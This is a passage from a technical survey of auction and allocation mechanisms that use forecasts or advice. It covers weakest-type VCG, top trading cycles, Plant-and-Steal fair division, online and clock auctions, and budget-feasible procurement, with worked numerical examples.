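The integral comes from a third case in the proof, in which one buyer has a value z well above all the others but below the forecast H. The best price is then z, the forecast is too high by a factor of H/z, and the auction must earn the promised fraction of z. Values near z have density 1/z², so each requirement has weight z/z² = 1/z. A guarantee for overestimates by factors of 1 to 2 therefore adds as much to the integral as the same guarantee for factors of 2 to 4. Guaranteeing a fraction a for every overestimate up to a factor R adds a ln R.

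An auction with c + λr = 1 has no budget left for the integral, so it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of F over a range of overestimates, however narrow. Every auction on the frontier has this weakness. A seller who expects small errors should therefore give up some consistency or robustness.

Conversely, a seller can achieve any guarantee ρ that fits the budget, never increases with the error and starts no higher than c. Suppose the seller spends half the budget on the fallback auction, as before, and considers four ways to use the other half:

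- Post the forecast itself.
- Guarantee the same fraction for all overestimates up to a factor of 2. To do this, the seller posts half the forecast with probability 0.30 and a random price between half the forecast and the full forecast with probability 0.20.
- Post a price drawn uniformly between 0 and the forecast.
- Draw three such prices and post the highest.

The next table gives the guaranteed percentage of F, not counting the revenue from the fallback.

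| Forecast divided by best price | Forecast itself | Equal up to factor 2 | Uniform price | Highest of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 30 | 17 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The highest of three prices suits a seller who expects errors of a few per cent, and the second method suits one who trusts the forecast to within a factor of 2. A seller can use the uniform price without judging how accurate the forecast is. Its guarantee falls in proportion to 1/η whether the forecast is too high or too low, and Prasad and colleagues prove that no auction with the same robustness can guarantee a larger multiple of F/η.

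The budget also limits how slowly a guarantee can decline as the overestimate grows. A guaranteed fraction proportional to 1/(1 + ln η) for all overestimates would make the integral infinite, so no auction can achieve it. A fraction proportional to 1/(1 + ln η)^θ is possible for any θ above 1, but as θ approaches 1, the fraction guaranteed for an exact forecast shrinks to zero.

### What one number leaves out

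A seller with a forecast for every buyer can have perfect consistency and still guarantee F₂/4.42. If the seller has only a price forecast, perfect consistency rules out any robustness, and guaranteeing F₂/4.42 limits consistency to about 45%. Consistency with a price forecast is also measured against a lower benchmark, F, which allows only one price. Suppose there are 100 buyers and the k-th buyer's value is 100/k, so the values run from 100 down to 1. No single price earns more than 100, but the values add up to about 519.

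Forecasts for individual buyers are useful even when the most important one is wrong. In the earlier market where three buyers valued a copy at 10, a seller who posted a forecast price of 1,000 earned nothing. If she had instead predicted values of 1,000, 10 and 10 and charged each buyer the predicted value, the second and third would still have paid 10 each.

Prasad and colleagues argue that a price is much easier to predict than individual values, and give a market where individual forecasts must fail. With ten buyers, for example, one might value a copy at 1 and each of the others at either 1 or 1.10, depending on a coin toss. A price of 1 always earns 10 and a price of 1.10 earns at most 9.90, so the best price is always 1, even though nobody can predict the individual values. This example is weaker than it looks, because the error-tolerant auction of Lu, Wan and Zhang can sell to all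 ten buyers at that price using individual predictions. If the seller predicts 1.05 for everyone and sets γ = 1.05, the auction can offer each buyer a price of 1.05/1.05 = 1.

The advantage of forecasting a price rather than each buyer's value is clearer when values vary widely and the seller can't tell the buyers apart. Suppose 500 of 1,000 buyers value a copy at 10 and the other 500 at 1. The best price is 10, which earns 5,000, and a seller who knows these proportions can predict it exactly. But if she has to predict the same value for every buyer, she will be wrong by a factor of at least 3.16 for at least half of them.

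## Allocating many items: advice in payments, allowed outcomes and starting endowments

A seller with unlimited copies can deal with each buyer separately. When bidders compete for several different items, an item that one bidder wins is unavailable to the others, and each bidder may have a separate value for every possible bundle. VCG remains truthful, but it often raises very little revenue, and computing the best allocation can take too long. If the designer can't use payments, as when a council assigns flats to tenants, VCG can't be used. Advice can help with each of these problems.

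### Payments: the weakest type

Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6. VCG charges the first bidder 6, the value the other bidder would have got if she had stayed away. In effect, it compares the outcome with one where her value is 0. If the seller has advice that her value is at least 8, the mechanism of Balcan and colleagues instead compares the outcome with one where she is the least valuable type that fits the advice, a bidder with value 8. That bidder would also have won, for a total value of 8. The other bidder gets nothing in the actual outcome, so the first bidder pays 8 − 0 = 8.

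Let w again be the highest total value that any outcome can achieve, a* the best outcome for the reported types, and Tᵢ the set of types that fit the advice about agent i. The payment is

pᵢ = min over θ̃ᵢ in Tᵢ of w(θ̃ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ(a*).

This mechanism is *weakest-type VCG*, which adapts an idea from the economists Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry. Ordinary VCG is the special case where Tᵢ includes a type that values everything at 0. The agent's own report does not appear in the first term, so weakest-type VCG is truthful for the same reason as ordinary VCG.

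For a single item, the advice just sets a price floor of 8. With several items, it can affect prices less directly. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, two bidders each want one of two items:

| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | 4 |

The best allocation gives Y to bidder 1 and X to bidder 2, for a total value of 15. VCG collects nothing, because neither bidder would get more if the other stayed away. If the seller has advice that bidder 1 values X at 7 or more, the weakest type consistent with it values X at 7 and Y at 0. If bidder 1 had that type, the best allocation would give X to her and Y to bidder 2, for a total value of 11. Bidder 2 actually gets a value of 5 from X, so bidder 1 pays 11 − 5 = 6 for Y, even though the advice was only about X.

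In weakest-type VCG, the weakest type changes prices but never takes an item. The seller could not get the same result by entering the weakest type as a fake bidder, because a fake bid of 7 for X would beat bidder 2's bid of 5 and leave him with nothing.

If the advice is certain to be right, the seller insists on the efficient allocation, and the possible types form a convex set, no truthful mechanism can earn more without sometimes charging agents more than their value. In the single-item example, bidder 1's value could be exactly 8, in which case she would have to win and pay at most 8. Her price can't depend on her own report, so she also pays at most 8 when her value is 10.

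### When the advice is too high

If the advice is "at least 12", the price becomes 12. Bidder 1 refuses it and the item stays unsold, so revenue and total value are both zero. VCG would have produced revenue of 6 and a total value of 10.

The random discount described earlier is a special case of Balcan and colleagues' remedy. Let Δ be the amount by which the advice raises the price above the VCG price. The seller picks a rate L above 1 and a number of steps K, draws k at random from 0, 1, …, K, and subtracts Δ/Lᵏ from the advised price. The result is the VCG price when k = 0 and gets closer to the advised price as k increases. The next table uses L = 2 and K = 3 for the bidders with values 10 and 6.

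| Advice about bidder 1 | Possible prices | Revenue if the seller trusts the advice | Average revenue with random prices | Average total value with random prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 6, 7, 7.50, 7.75 | 8 | 7.06 | 10 |
| At least 10 | 6, 8, 9, 9.50 | 10 | 8.13 | 10 |
| At least 10.50 | 6, 8.25, 9.38, 9.94 | 0 | 8.39 | 10 |
| At least 12 | 6, 9, 10.50, 11.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 5 |
| At least 20 | 6, 13, 16.50, 18.25 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

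VCG earns 6 in every case. A 5% overestimate raises revenue slightly here, because every possible price is still below 10. With a 20% overestimate, the seller would have done better without any advice.

The general guarantees follow the same pattern. If the advice does not overestimate what agent i adds to total value, she always takes part, and she pays at least her VCG price. With L = 2 and exact advice, her average payment also falls short of her full value by at most 2Δ/(K+1). If the advice overestimates by an amount err, she takes part whenever the discount is at least err. The probability of this is

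(1 + min{K, k*}) / (1 + K), where k* = ⌊log_L(Δ/err)⌋,

or 1/(1+K) if the result is smaller. For the advice "at least 12", err is 2 and Δ is 6, so k* is 1 and the probability is ½. However bad the advice, she takes part with probability at least 1/(K+1), and her average payment is at least this share of her VCG price. With K = 3, the seller gives up at most half of Δ when the advice is exact and keeps at least a quarter of VCG's revenue when it is badly wrong. With K = 9, these figures are a fifth and a tenth.

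Balcan and colleagues also prove a limit on the revenue of any such mechanism. They require the outcome to be efficient whenever the advice is correct, so no agent's average payment can exceed the weakest-type price. They draw each agent's value at random so that it exceeds z with probability 1/z, as in the proof about unlimited copies, but cap it at the advised minimum m. Charging any price between 1 and m earns 1 on average, while the average value is 1 + ln m. A mechanism with VCG-type payments can therefore collect at most 1/(1 + ln m) of the total value, or 18% for m = 100.

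They conclude that their mechanism can't be improved much, because its worst-case loss is also logarithmic. But when m = 100, the advice in this construction is too high 99% of the time, usually by a wide margin. So the result does not show how much a better mechanism could earn when the errors are small.

Some advice doesn't raise the VCG price. A real-estate agent may know that a buyer values a flat with a city view three times as much as one on the first floor, but not how much she values either. The weakest type that fits this description values both flats at almost nothing, so it adds nothing to the price. If the ratio is certain and all values lie between 1 and H, the seller can draw the scale of the buyer's values at random from powers of two. For H = 1,024, this guarantees welfare of at least 10% of the best total value and revenue of at least 5%. If the buyer's values depend on two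 unknown numbers instead of one, the revenue guarantee drops to 0.25%.

### Allowed outcomes: adding the recommendation to the list

With 20 items, three bidders and the option of leaving items unsold, there are about a trillion possible allocations, and VCG has to find the best one. If the seller uses an allocation that is good but not optimal, VCG-style payments may no longer be truthful. Designers therefore often fix a smaller set of allocations A′ before anyone bids, find the best allocation in A′ exactly, and compute VCG payments within it. This is a simple case of the affine maximizer from the first section, so it is truthful.

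Christodoulou and colleagues add the recommended allocation to the list A′. The extended list is still fixed before anyone bids, so bidding honestly remains best. The chosen allocation is at least as good as both the recommendation and the best allocation on the original list. If the original mechanism has ratio ρ_M, the new ratio is at most min{ρ̂, ρ_M}, where ρ̂ is again the quality of the recommendation. Consistency is 1, and robustness is still ρ_M.

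One of the mechanisms they extend sells many identical units to n bidders. It divides the units into n² equal bundles and allocates whole bundles to maximize total value, which gives a ratio of 2. Suppose there are 100 units and two bidders, so each bundle has 25 units. Bidder 1 needs at least 30 units and values them at 10, while bidder 2 needs at least 70 and values them at 9. Bidder 1 therefore needs two bundles and bidder 2 needs three, but there are only four, so bidder 1 wins and pays 9. If the recommendation is to split the units 30 to 70, the extended mechanism serves both bidders, and the total value rises from 10 to 19. If the recommended split is 10 to 90, it would serve only bidder 2, for a total value of 9, so the mechanism rejects it and bidder 1 still wins.

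The good recommendation also reduces the seller's revenue from 9 to 0. With it, neither bidder deprives the other of anything, so neither pays. This method is for designers who care about total value.

Running two procedures and keeping the better result, which an earlier section warned against, is safe here because the mechanism carries out a single maximization and computes all payments from the combined list. However, the recommendation must not depend on the current bids, because a bidder could then change the list by lying.

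In scheduling, the same kind of advice forced a trade-off between consistency and robustness because VCG does not minimize the makespan. In these auctions, the designer wants to maximize total value, and VCG does that. The losses come from limited computing power, and with unlimited power ordinary VCG would be optimal without advice. Because VCG and the designer have the same objective, the designer could also add recommendations from several programs without lowering the total value.

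A recommendation can help more when the original list is worse. For identical units, the ratio is only 2. For m different items, the mechanisms that Christodoulou and colleagues extend have ratios of order m/log m if bidders can value bundles in any way, and √(m/log m) if a bundle is never worth more than its parts. With hundreds of items, even a mediocre recommendation could be far better than these guarantees.

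### Starting endowments: houses without money

Suppose n tenants must divide n houses among themselves, one each, without payments. Christodoulou and colleagues start from a recommended assignment, treat each tenant as the owner of her recommended house, and let the tenants trade. They use a well-known procedure called *top trading cycles*:

1. Each tenant points to the owner of her favorite house among those that remain.
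2. At least one cycle forms. A tenant who points to herself counts as a cycle of one.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the house she pointed to and leaves.
4. The remaining tenants start again.

The procedure is truthful. Each tenant gets her favorite among the houses still available when she leaves. The houses assigned earlier went to tenants who pointed only at each other, and she could not have broken those cycles by pointing elsewhere.

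Nobody ends up with a house she likes less than the recommended one, so the total value is at least that of the recommendation. A worst-case guarantee requires a common scale for the tenants' values. If every tenant's favorite house is worth 1 and her least favorite 0, at least one tenant gets her favorite in the first round, so the total is at least 1. No allocation is worth more than n in total, so the ratio is at most min{ρ̂, n}. If each tenant's values add up to 1 instead, her favorite may be worth only 1/n, and the bound becomes min{ρ̂, n²}.

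Suppose three tenants value three houses as follows:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tenant B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tenant C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The best assignment gives them houses 1, 2 and 3 in that order, for a total of 2.9. The results for four recommendations are:

| Houses recommended for A, B, C | Total without trading | Total after trading | Ratio |
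|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.42 |

When the recommendation is 1, 3, 2, tenants B and C swap houses and reach the best assignment. When it is 2, 3, 1, tenant A already owns her favorite house and has no reason to trade. Tenant B would gain 0.9 from that house and A would lose only 0.1 by moving to house 1, but without money B cannot compensate her. This recommendation has a higher total than the two that trading improves, but it leads to the worst result. A recommendation's quality limits how bad the outcome can be but does not predict how much trading will add.

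Christodoulou and colleagues also prove that no truthful, *neutral* and *nonbossy* mechanism can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the houses only renames the result, and nonbossy if nobody can change another tenant's house without changing her own.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem compares the mechanism with a class of neutral mechanisms that does not include it. For a fixed recommendation, if two tenants both want a house that one of them owns, the owner keeps it. A neutral rule would favor the same tenant whichever of their two houses they both wanted. This hardly matters for consistency and robustness, because a consistency of 1 cannot be improved, and every deterministic truthful mechanism has a worst-case ratio of order n or n², depending on the scale.

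Lotteries do much better in the worst case. If the tenants choose houses one after another in a random order, the ratio is of order √n without any advice. A council could toss a coin to choose between this lottery and trading from the recommended assignment. This combination is universally truthful and has a consistency of at most 2 and a robustness of order √n.

### Assignments with private compatibilities

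Without a common scale for values, deterministic mechanisms can't make good use of such a recommendation. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one job, two workers and advice to give the job to worker 1. If worker 1 values the job at 1 and worker 2 values it at almost nothing, any mechanism with bounded consistency must follow the advice. If worker 2 instead values it at a million, any mechanism with bounded robustness must give it to worker 2. But then worker 2 would always claim to value it at a million, so a deterministic truthful mechanism with bounded consistency must always follow the advice.

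They therefore study the *private graph model*, which Shaddin Dughmi and Arpita Ghosh introduced. In this model, the designer knows each agent's value for each resource, but only the agent knows which resources she can use. For example, an agency may know what each worker would earn on each shift, but only the worker knows which shifts she can work. A shift she can't work is worth nothing to her. The advice is a recommended assignment.

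For one-to-one assignments, their mechanism adapts the deferred acceptance algorithm of David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Workers propose to shifts, each shift provisionally keeps the proposer highest in its ranking, and the rejected workers propose to other shifts. A worker may move up the ranking for her recommended shift, depending on the values and on a confidence parameter γ of at least 1. The mechanism is truthful, even for groups of workers who coordinate their reports. Its consistency is 1 + 1/γ and its robustness is 1 + γ. For γ = 1, both are 2, the best ratio a deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve without advice. For γ = 4, they are 1.25 and 5.

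Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better trade-off. An example with γ = 2 shows why. Worker 1 would earn 101 on shift a and 100 on shift b, while worker 2 would earn 52 on a and 51 on b. The recommendation gives b to worker 1 and a to worker 2.

| Shifts worker 1 can work | Shifts worker 2 can work | Best total | What the mechanism must do | Its total |
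|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | 152 | Follow the recommendation | 152 |
| a | a | 101 | Give a to worker 2 | 52 |
| a | a, b | 152 | Give a to worker 2 | 52 |

When worker 1 can work both shifts and worker 2 can work only a, the recommendation is optimal. Giving a to worker 1 would earn only 101, and the ratio of 152/101 would exceed the required consistency of 1.5, so the mechanism must give her b. If she could get a by reporting that she can work only a, she would hide that she can work b. Worker 2 must therefore also get a when both workers report that they can work only a. If worker 2 can also work b but worker 1 still reports only a, worker 2 must still get a, or she would hide that she can work b. The total is then 52 when it could have been 152, a ratio of about 2.9.

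Randomization improves the average robustness at the same consistency. It also helps when agents have different sizes and several can share a resource up to its capacity. For two such problems, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues choose at random among their matching mechanism, a greedy mechanism and the recommended assignment. The mixture has a consistency of 1 + 3/γ and a robustness of 3 + γ on average, although none of the three has bounded robustness alone.

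### Fair division: Plant-and-Steal

Two heirs who divide an estate of m indivisible items may care more about each getting a fair share than about high total value. The usual measure of a fair share is the *maximin share*, the most an heir could guarantee herself if she divided the items into two bundles and received the worse one. An heir who values four items at 5, 4, 3 and 2 can split them into 5 + 2 and 4 + 3, so her maximin share is 7.

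If one heir divides the items and the other chooses a bundle, both can get their maximin share. But a divider who knows the other heir's tastes can gain by dividing dishonestly. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for m items, no truthful mechanism guarantees both heirs more than a fraction 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their share. A trivial mechanism achieves this fraction by letting one heir pick a single item and giving the other the rest. A coin toss for the whole estate would be fair on average, but one heir would get nothing, so researchers usually want a guarantee that holds for every outcome.

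Cohen, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Plant-and-Steal*, use a forecast of how each heir ranks the items, which is easier to predict than exact values. Their mechanism has three steps:

1. **Divide.** The heirs take turns according to the forecast, each receiving her highest-ranked remaining item. This creates two tentative bundles.
2. **Plant.** The mechanism takes each heir's predicted favorite from her own bundle and puts it in the other's.
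3. **Steal.** Each heir takes back one item of her choice from the other's bundle.

Suppose the heirs value six items as follows, and the forecast has both rankings right.

| | Car | Piano | Painting | Rug | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heir 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Heir 2 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The first step gives heir 1 the car, the piano and the rug, and heir 2 the painting, the clock and the lamp. The second step swaps the car and the painting. Heir 1 then takes back the car and heir 2 takes back the painting, so both end up with their original bundles. These are worth 22 to heir 1 and 19 to heir 2, above their maximin shares of 15 and 17.

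Suppose the forecast is wrong about heir 1, who really values the painting and the clock at 10 each and everything else at nothing. Her tentative bundle is worthless to her. In the last step she can choose from the clock, the lamp and the car, so she takes the clock, which gives her 10, her maximin share.

The mechanism is truthful because it uses the reports only in the last step. The items available to an heir depend only on the forecast, and she can't influence which item the other heir takes from her, so she just wants her favorite of the available items.

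Each heir ends up with at least one of her two favorite items, because she can take one if it is in the other heir's bundle, and if both are in her own bundle, the other heir can take only one. In any split into two bundles, one bundle lacks her top item. If she ends up with k items, that bundle is worth at most the other k − 1 items she holds plus m − k times her second favorite, so she gets at least 1/(m − k) of her maximin share. Taking turns gives each heir at least ⌊m/2⌋ items, which makes the mechanism ⌈m/2⌉-robust. For an even number of items, this is as good as any truthful mechanism can do without advice.

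Consistency is 2, because taking turns can give the second heir as little as about half her share. If she receives two items per turn instead, consistency improves to 1.5, but robustness worsens to ⌊2m/3⌋ for m items. With 30 items, this change worsens robustness from 15 to 20.

Even with perfect advice, no truthful mechanism with bounded robustness can guarantee both heirs their full shares. Cohen and colleagues prove that the consistency of such a mechanism is at best 6/5, however detailed the prediction. Suppose both heirs value five items at ½, ½, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Each has a maximin share of 1, because the two larger items are together worth 1, as are the three smaller ones. A characterization by Amanatidis and colleagues implies that a truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio must give each heir one of the two larger items when their values are identical. One heir then gets at most one of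 the smaller items, for a total of at most 5/6.

If the forecast has d pairs of items in the wrong order for an heir, the ratio is at most 2√d + 6. The bound grows with √d because at most √d good items can be misplaced. If more were, more than √d worse items would have taken their places in the ranking, and each misplaced item would be in the wrong order with each replacement, making more than d wrong pairs. With 100 items, the bound is below the worst-case ratio of 50 if fewer than 484 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong. The bound is loose for small errors, since at d = 0 it gives 6 instead of 2.

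The forecast can also be much shorter than a full ranking. Suppose the items are taken in any fixed order until those taken make up half of the total value for one of the heirs. She gets these items and the other heir gets the rest. A forecast of this division needs only the stopping point and the name of the heir, which takes 11 bits for 1,000 items. With this forecast, Plant-and-Steal is 4-consistent and (m − 1)-robust. A longer forecast, on the order of (log m)/ε bits, improves these guarantees to 2 + ε and ⌈m/2⌉.

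For more than two agents, the mechanism first lets each agent who is predicted to value a single item at no less than half her maximin share choose one item and leave. The others take turns picking items according to the forecast. The mechanism then splits these agents into two halves, places each agent's predicted favorite among the other half's items, and lets each agent take one item from the other half in a set order. It repeats this within each half until every agent is alone. An agent never takes from the same pool twice, so she has no reason to choose anything but her favorite.

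Consistency is still 2, but the robustness guarantee is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues guarantee each agent at least 1/(m − ⌈3n/2⌉ − 1) of the share she could secure for herself if ⌈3n/2⌉ people were dividing the items. With 10 agents and 100 items, that is 1/84 of her share in a division among 15 people. If nine agents picked one item each and the tenth took the rest, everyone would get at least 1/46 of her share in a division among 10 people. This is a stronger guarantee because both the fraction and the share are larger.

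## Sales that unfold over time: testing the advice as bidders act

The mechanisms described so far collect every report before choosing an outcome. If bidders arrive and leave over time, or drop out one by one, a seller can test a forecast on some of them and use the result on others. This avoids the failure of the switching rule, under which a bidder could make the forecast look wrong and then get the lower price herself. A bidder who has already left gains nothing from what the seller learns from her bid, so the difficult cases involve bidders who are still present when the price changes.

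### Watch, offer, then sell

*Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* studies a seller with one item and n bidders who arrive and depart over time. The values and time slots can be worst-case, but they are matched at random. A bidder can lie about her value, delay announcing her arrival, or give a false departure time. The seller has a forecast of the highest value.

The Three-Phase auction is simplest when only one bidder is present at a time. The seller picks a confidence level α between 0 and 1 and then does the following:

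1. Watch the first (1−α)n/2 bidders without selling.
2. Offer the item to the next αn bidders at the forecast price, or at the highest value seen so far if that is higher.
3. Offer it to the remaining bidders at the highest value seen so far.

With 100 bidders and α = 0.5, the phases cover 25, 50 and 25 bidders. The guarantees are fractions of revenue, so higher is better. If the forecast is right, the highest bidder buys at her full value whenever she is in the second phase. She is in that phase with probability α, so consistency is α.

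Robustness is measured against the second-highest value, the most a seller without advice can guarantee even when all the bidders are present at once. If the forecast is too high, everyone refuses it, but the seller still earns the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder comes in one of the first two phases and the highest bidder comes in the third. This happens with probability about (1+α)/2 × (1−α)/2. If the forecast is too low, the seller earns at least the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder comes in the first phase and the highest comes later, because every price is then between their two values. This has the same probability, so robustness is (1−α²)/4.

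For α = 0.5, the Three-Phase auction has a robustness of 0.1875. The best known auction without advice guarantees ¼ of the second-highest value, so a fair coin toss between running that auction and posting the forecast as a price has a robustness of 0.125. At any consistency α, the Three-Phase auction's robustness is 1+α times that of the coin toss. If the coin toss leads the seller to post a forecast that is too high, the seller earns nothing. In the Three-Phase auction, bidders who refuse such a forecast still help to set the price for the third phase.

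### Bidders who could wait for a lower price

When bidders overlap, the switching failure can return. Suppose the forecast is 100, and the highest value among bidders who have left by the end of the second phase is 60. A bidder with value 120 arrives in the second phase and plans to stay into the third. If accepting the forecast price always meant paying 100, she could bid 90 instead, wait for the price to fall and buy for 60.

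The auction prevents this by basing her price on what would have happened without her, which depends only on the other bidders' reports. If nobody else would have bought at 100, and no bidder ahead of her in a fixed tie-breaking order would have bought when the price fell, she could have had the item for 60 by waiting. She therefore pays 60, even though she accepted 100. Otherwise, she would have lost the item by waiting, and she pays 100.

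Bidders also gain nothing by lying about when they arrive or leave. The winner receives the item only at the departure time she reported. If a bidder who has to leave during the second phase claims that she will stay for the third, she gets the item too late for it to be worth anything to her. If she delays announcing her arrival, she only gives others more time to buy first.

An error-tolerant version multiplies the forecast by a number γ below 1 in the second phase, adding a safety margin as in one-shot auctions. This lowers consistency to αγ but leaves robustness at (1−α²)/4.

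The paper proves that, for large n, the original trade-off is the best possible within a class of auctions. These auctions can refuse to sell to a bidder or offer her a price, which must be either a value seen earlier or the larger of such a value and the forecast. The error-tolerant version is outside the class because it discounts the forecast.

The guarantee of ¼ is optimal for auctions that never charge more than the highest value seen so far. Nobody knows whether other truthful auctions could do better, even without advice. The best known upper limit for truthful auctions in general is ⅔. A seller who has seen a highest value of 50 could gamble on a price of 100, and it is hard to rule out that this is a good strategy when the gaps between values are large. The paper conjectures that ¼ is the true limit.

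### Rising prices

In a *clock auction*, bidders reveal information by dropping out. Suppose a ferry company has one boat and must choose between a northern and a southern route, each with its own potential passengers. It wants to maximize the trip's total value to the passengers it carries. Each potential passenger sees a personal price that starts near zero and never falls, and she can stay or leave for good. The auction ends when the company can serve everyone who remains, and those passengers pay their current prices.

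Passengers can easily see that their best strategy is to stay until the price exceeds their value. Leaving earlier gets them nothing, and if they stay, they can still leave later without paying. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites experimental evidence that people follow this strategy in clock auctions but often misreport their values in sealed-bid auctions where truthful bidding is optimal. Winners also never have to reveal their full value, and the auctioneer cannot secretly mishandle bids.

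The drawback is that the company learns a passenger's exact value only when it loses her. Suppose the northern passengers' values are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/100, which add up to about 5.2. In the worst case, every price increase reaches a passenger who refuses it. When ten passengers remain, none of their prices can be above 1/10, so the company can be sure only that they are worth 1 in total. Without advice, the approximation ratio of a deterministic clock auction must therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of bidders. In *Optimal Deterministic Clock Auctions and Beyond*, Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and Schoepflin present the water-filling auction, which achieves this growth rate. It repeatedly finds the group that would currently pay the most and raises the lowest price outside that group. Its ratio is at most 2Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, or about 15 for 1,000 bidders.

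### How advice steers the clock

Gkatzelis, Schoepflin and Tan (2024), in *Clock Auctions Augmented with Unreliable Advice*, add a prediction of which set of bidders has the highest total value. The prediction affects only the order and size of the price increases, so the bidders' best strategy stays the same. If the prediction is the southern route, each round of the auction works as follows:

1. Set a revenue target R, ten times the previous one.
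2. Raise the northern prices until passengers with a total value of about γRHₙ have left.
3. Keep raising them until the remaining northern passengers would pay at least R in total.
4. Raise the southern prices until the remaining southern passengers would pay at least R in total.

If all the northern passengers leave, the boat goes south, and if all the southern passengers leave, it goes north. When there are more than two possible groups, the auction ends with water-filling among the remaining bidders outside the predicted set.

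The factor Hₙ comes from how bidders leave. If k southern passengers remain and would pay less than R in total at equal prices, the next one to leave has a value below R/k. The values of the passengers who leave in a round therefore total at most RHₙ. Because the target grows tenfold each round, the values of all who have left so far total at most (10/9)RHₙ. By then, northern passengers with a total value of at least γRHₙ have left. If the prediction is right, the southern route is worth at least as much as the northern one, so it has lost at most a fraction 10/(9γ) of its value. With γ = 10(1+ε)/(9ε), consistency is 1+ε. Robustness is of order (log n)/ε, and Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that no deterministic clock auction with this consistency can improve on this order.

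The company can also get bounds of the same order by tossing a coin. If it serves the predicted set for free with probability 1/(1+ε) and otherwise runs the water-filling auction, consistency is at most 1+ε and robustness is 2Hₙ(1+ε)/ε. For 1,000 bidders and ε = 1, consistency is at most 2 and robustness is about 30. The proof for the deterministic auction gives a robustness bound of about 450 in the ferry example, but that auction's guarantee holds every time, not only on average as with the coin toss.

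The deterministic auction can also tolerate prediction error up to a limit chosen in advance. If the best set is worth η times as much as the predicted one, and η is within that limit, the ratio is at most (1+ε)η. The robustness bound grows in proportion to the limit.

### A stronger promise and its price

The company might want the ratio to be at most αη for every error η, with no tolerance limit. This means guaranteeing at least 1/α of the predicted set's value, even when the prediction is wrong. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that for any constant α above 1, a deterministic clock auction with this guarantee has robustness at least of order n^(1/(α−1)) log n, and they give an auction that matches this bound. For α = 2, the order is n log n, which is worse than the ratio of n from serving the highest bidder.

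An example with α = 2 shows the problem. The northern passengers have the same values as before. Of the 100 southern passengers, 49 have values of 1, ⅓, ⅙, 1/10 and so on down to 1/1,225, while the other 51 have a value of 1/1,275 each. The southern route is worth 2 in total, and it is the predicted route. A tiny change to these values makes both of the following options break the promise:

- If the boat goes north, the company can be sure of a value of only 1, half the value of the southern route.
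- If the company raises southern prices until nine passengers remain, their prices are at most 1/45, so it can be sure that they are worth only 0.2. The passengers who have left were also worth 0.2. The same balance holds for any number of remaining passengers below 50.

The company must therefore go south while testing hardly any of those passengers. But if each of them is actually worth only 1/1,275, the southern trip is worth 0.08 in total, while the northern route would have been worth 5.2, about 66 times as much.

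A VCG mechanism whose allowed outcomes include the recommendation, as in the previous section, meets the guarantee with α = 1 and no loss of robustness. Unlike a sale that unfolds over time, VCG collects every bidder's value before choosing an outcome.

### A buyer with a fixed budget

*Online Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a buyer with a fixed budget. Suppose a city has 1,000 to spend on air-quality readings from phone owners. It knows how much each person's readings would add to its map, but only that person knows what providing them would cost. Readings add less when the city already has similar ones. The owners arrive in random order, and the city must hire or reject each one immediately.

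The forecast is the total value of the best set of owners that the city could afford if it knew all the costs. If this is 100 units, the city does one of two things:

- With probability 0.54, it offers each arriving owner 14.60 for every unit of value she would add, until it can no longer afford the next owner who accepts. This rate would spend the budget on 68.5 units. An owner who would add 5 units can take 73 or leave.
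- With probability 0.46, it pays the whole budget to the first owner who is worth at least 37 units alone.

An owner's price doesn't depend on the cost she reports, so the mechanism is universally truthful. If the forecast is right and one owner is worth more than 37 units, the second option is enough to meet the guarantee, because 0.46 × 37 is about 17.

If no owner is worth that much, the first option secures at least 31.5 units. Suppose every owner in the best set whom the city did not hire refused the price she was offered. Their costs add up to at most 1,000, so at this rate they would have added less than 68.5 units, and the city already has at least 31.5. If the money ran out instead, the owner whom the city couldn't afford would have cost at most 541, so the city had already spent at least 459, which buys 31.5 units. Since 0.54 × 31.5 is also about 17, the approximation ratio is about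 6 in every case.

Without a forecast, the city has to estimate the rate from roughly the first half of the owners, whom it can't hire. Amanatidis and colleagues reduce the best known ratio for this case from 1,710 to 146. They combine the two mechanisms by following the forecast with probability τ, so the ratio with a correct forecast is

1 / (τ/6 + (1−τ)/146).

For τ = ½, this is about 11.5, and the ratio for an arbitrarily bad forecast is at most 292.

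The second mechanism blends the forecast with a sample when setting the rate, so that the result depends less on a coin toss. It has a consistency of 95 and a robustness of 280. The first mechanism has better proven guarantees, because with τ = 0.48 it has the same robustness and a consistency of about 12. The robustness bound of 280 also applies only to forecasts that are too low. A forecast that is far too high pushes the offered rate towards zero, and almost everyone refuses. The second mechanism's bound gives no guarantee once the forecast exceeds about 1.8 times the true value. The first mechanism still has its sampling branch, which ignores the forecast.

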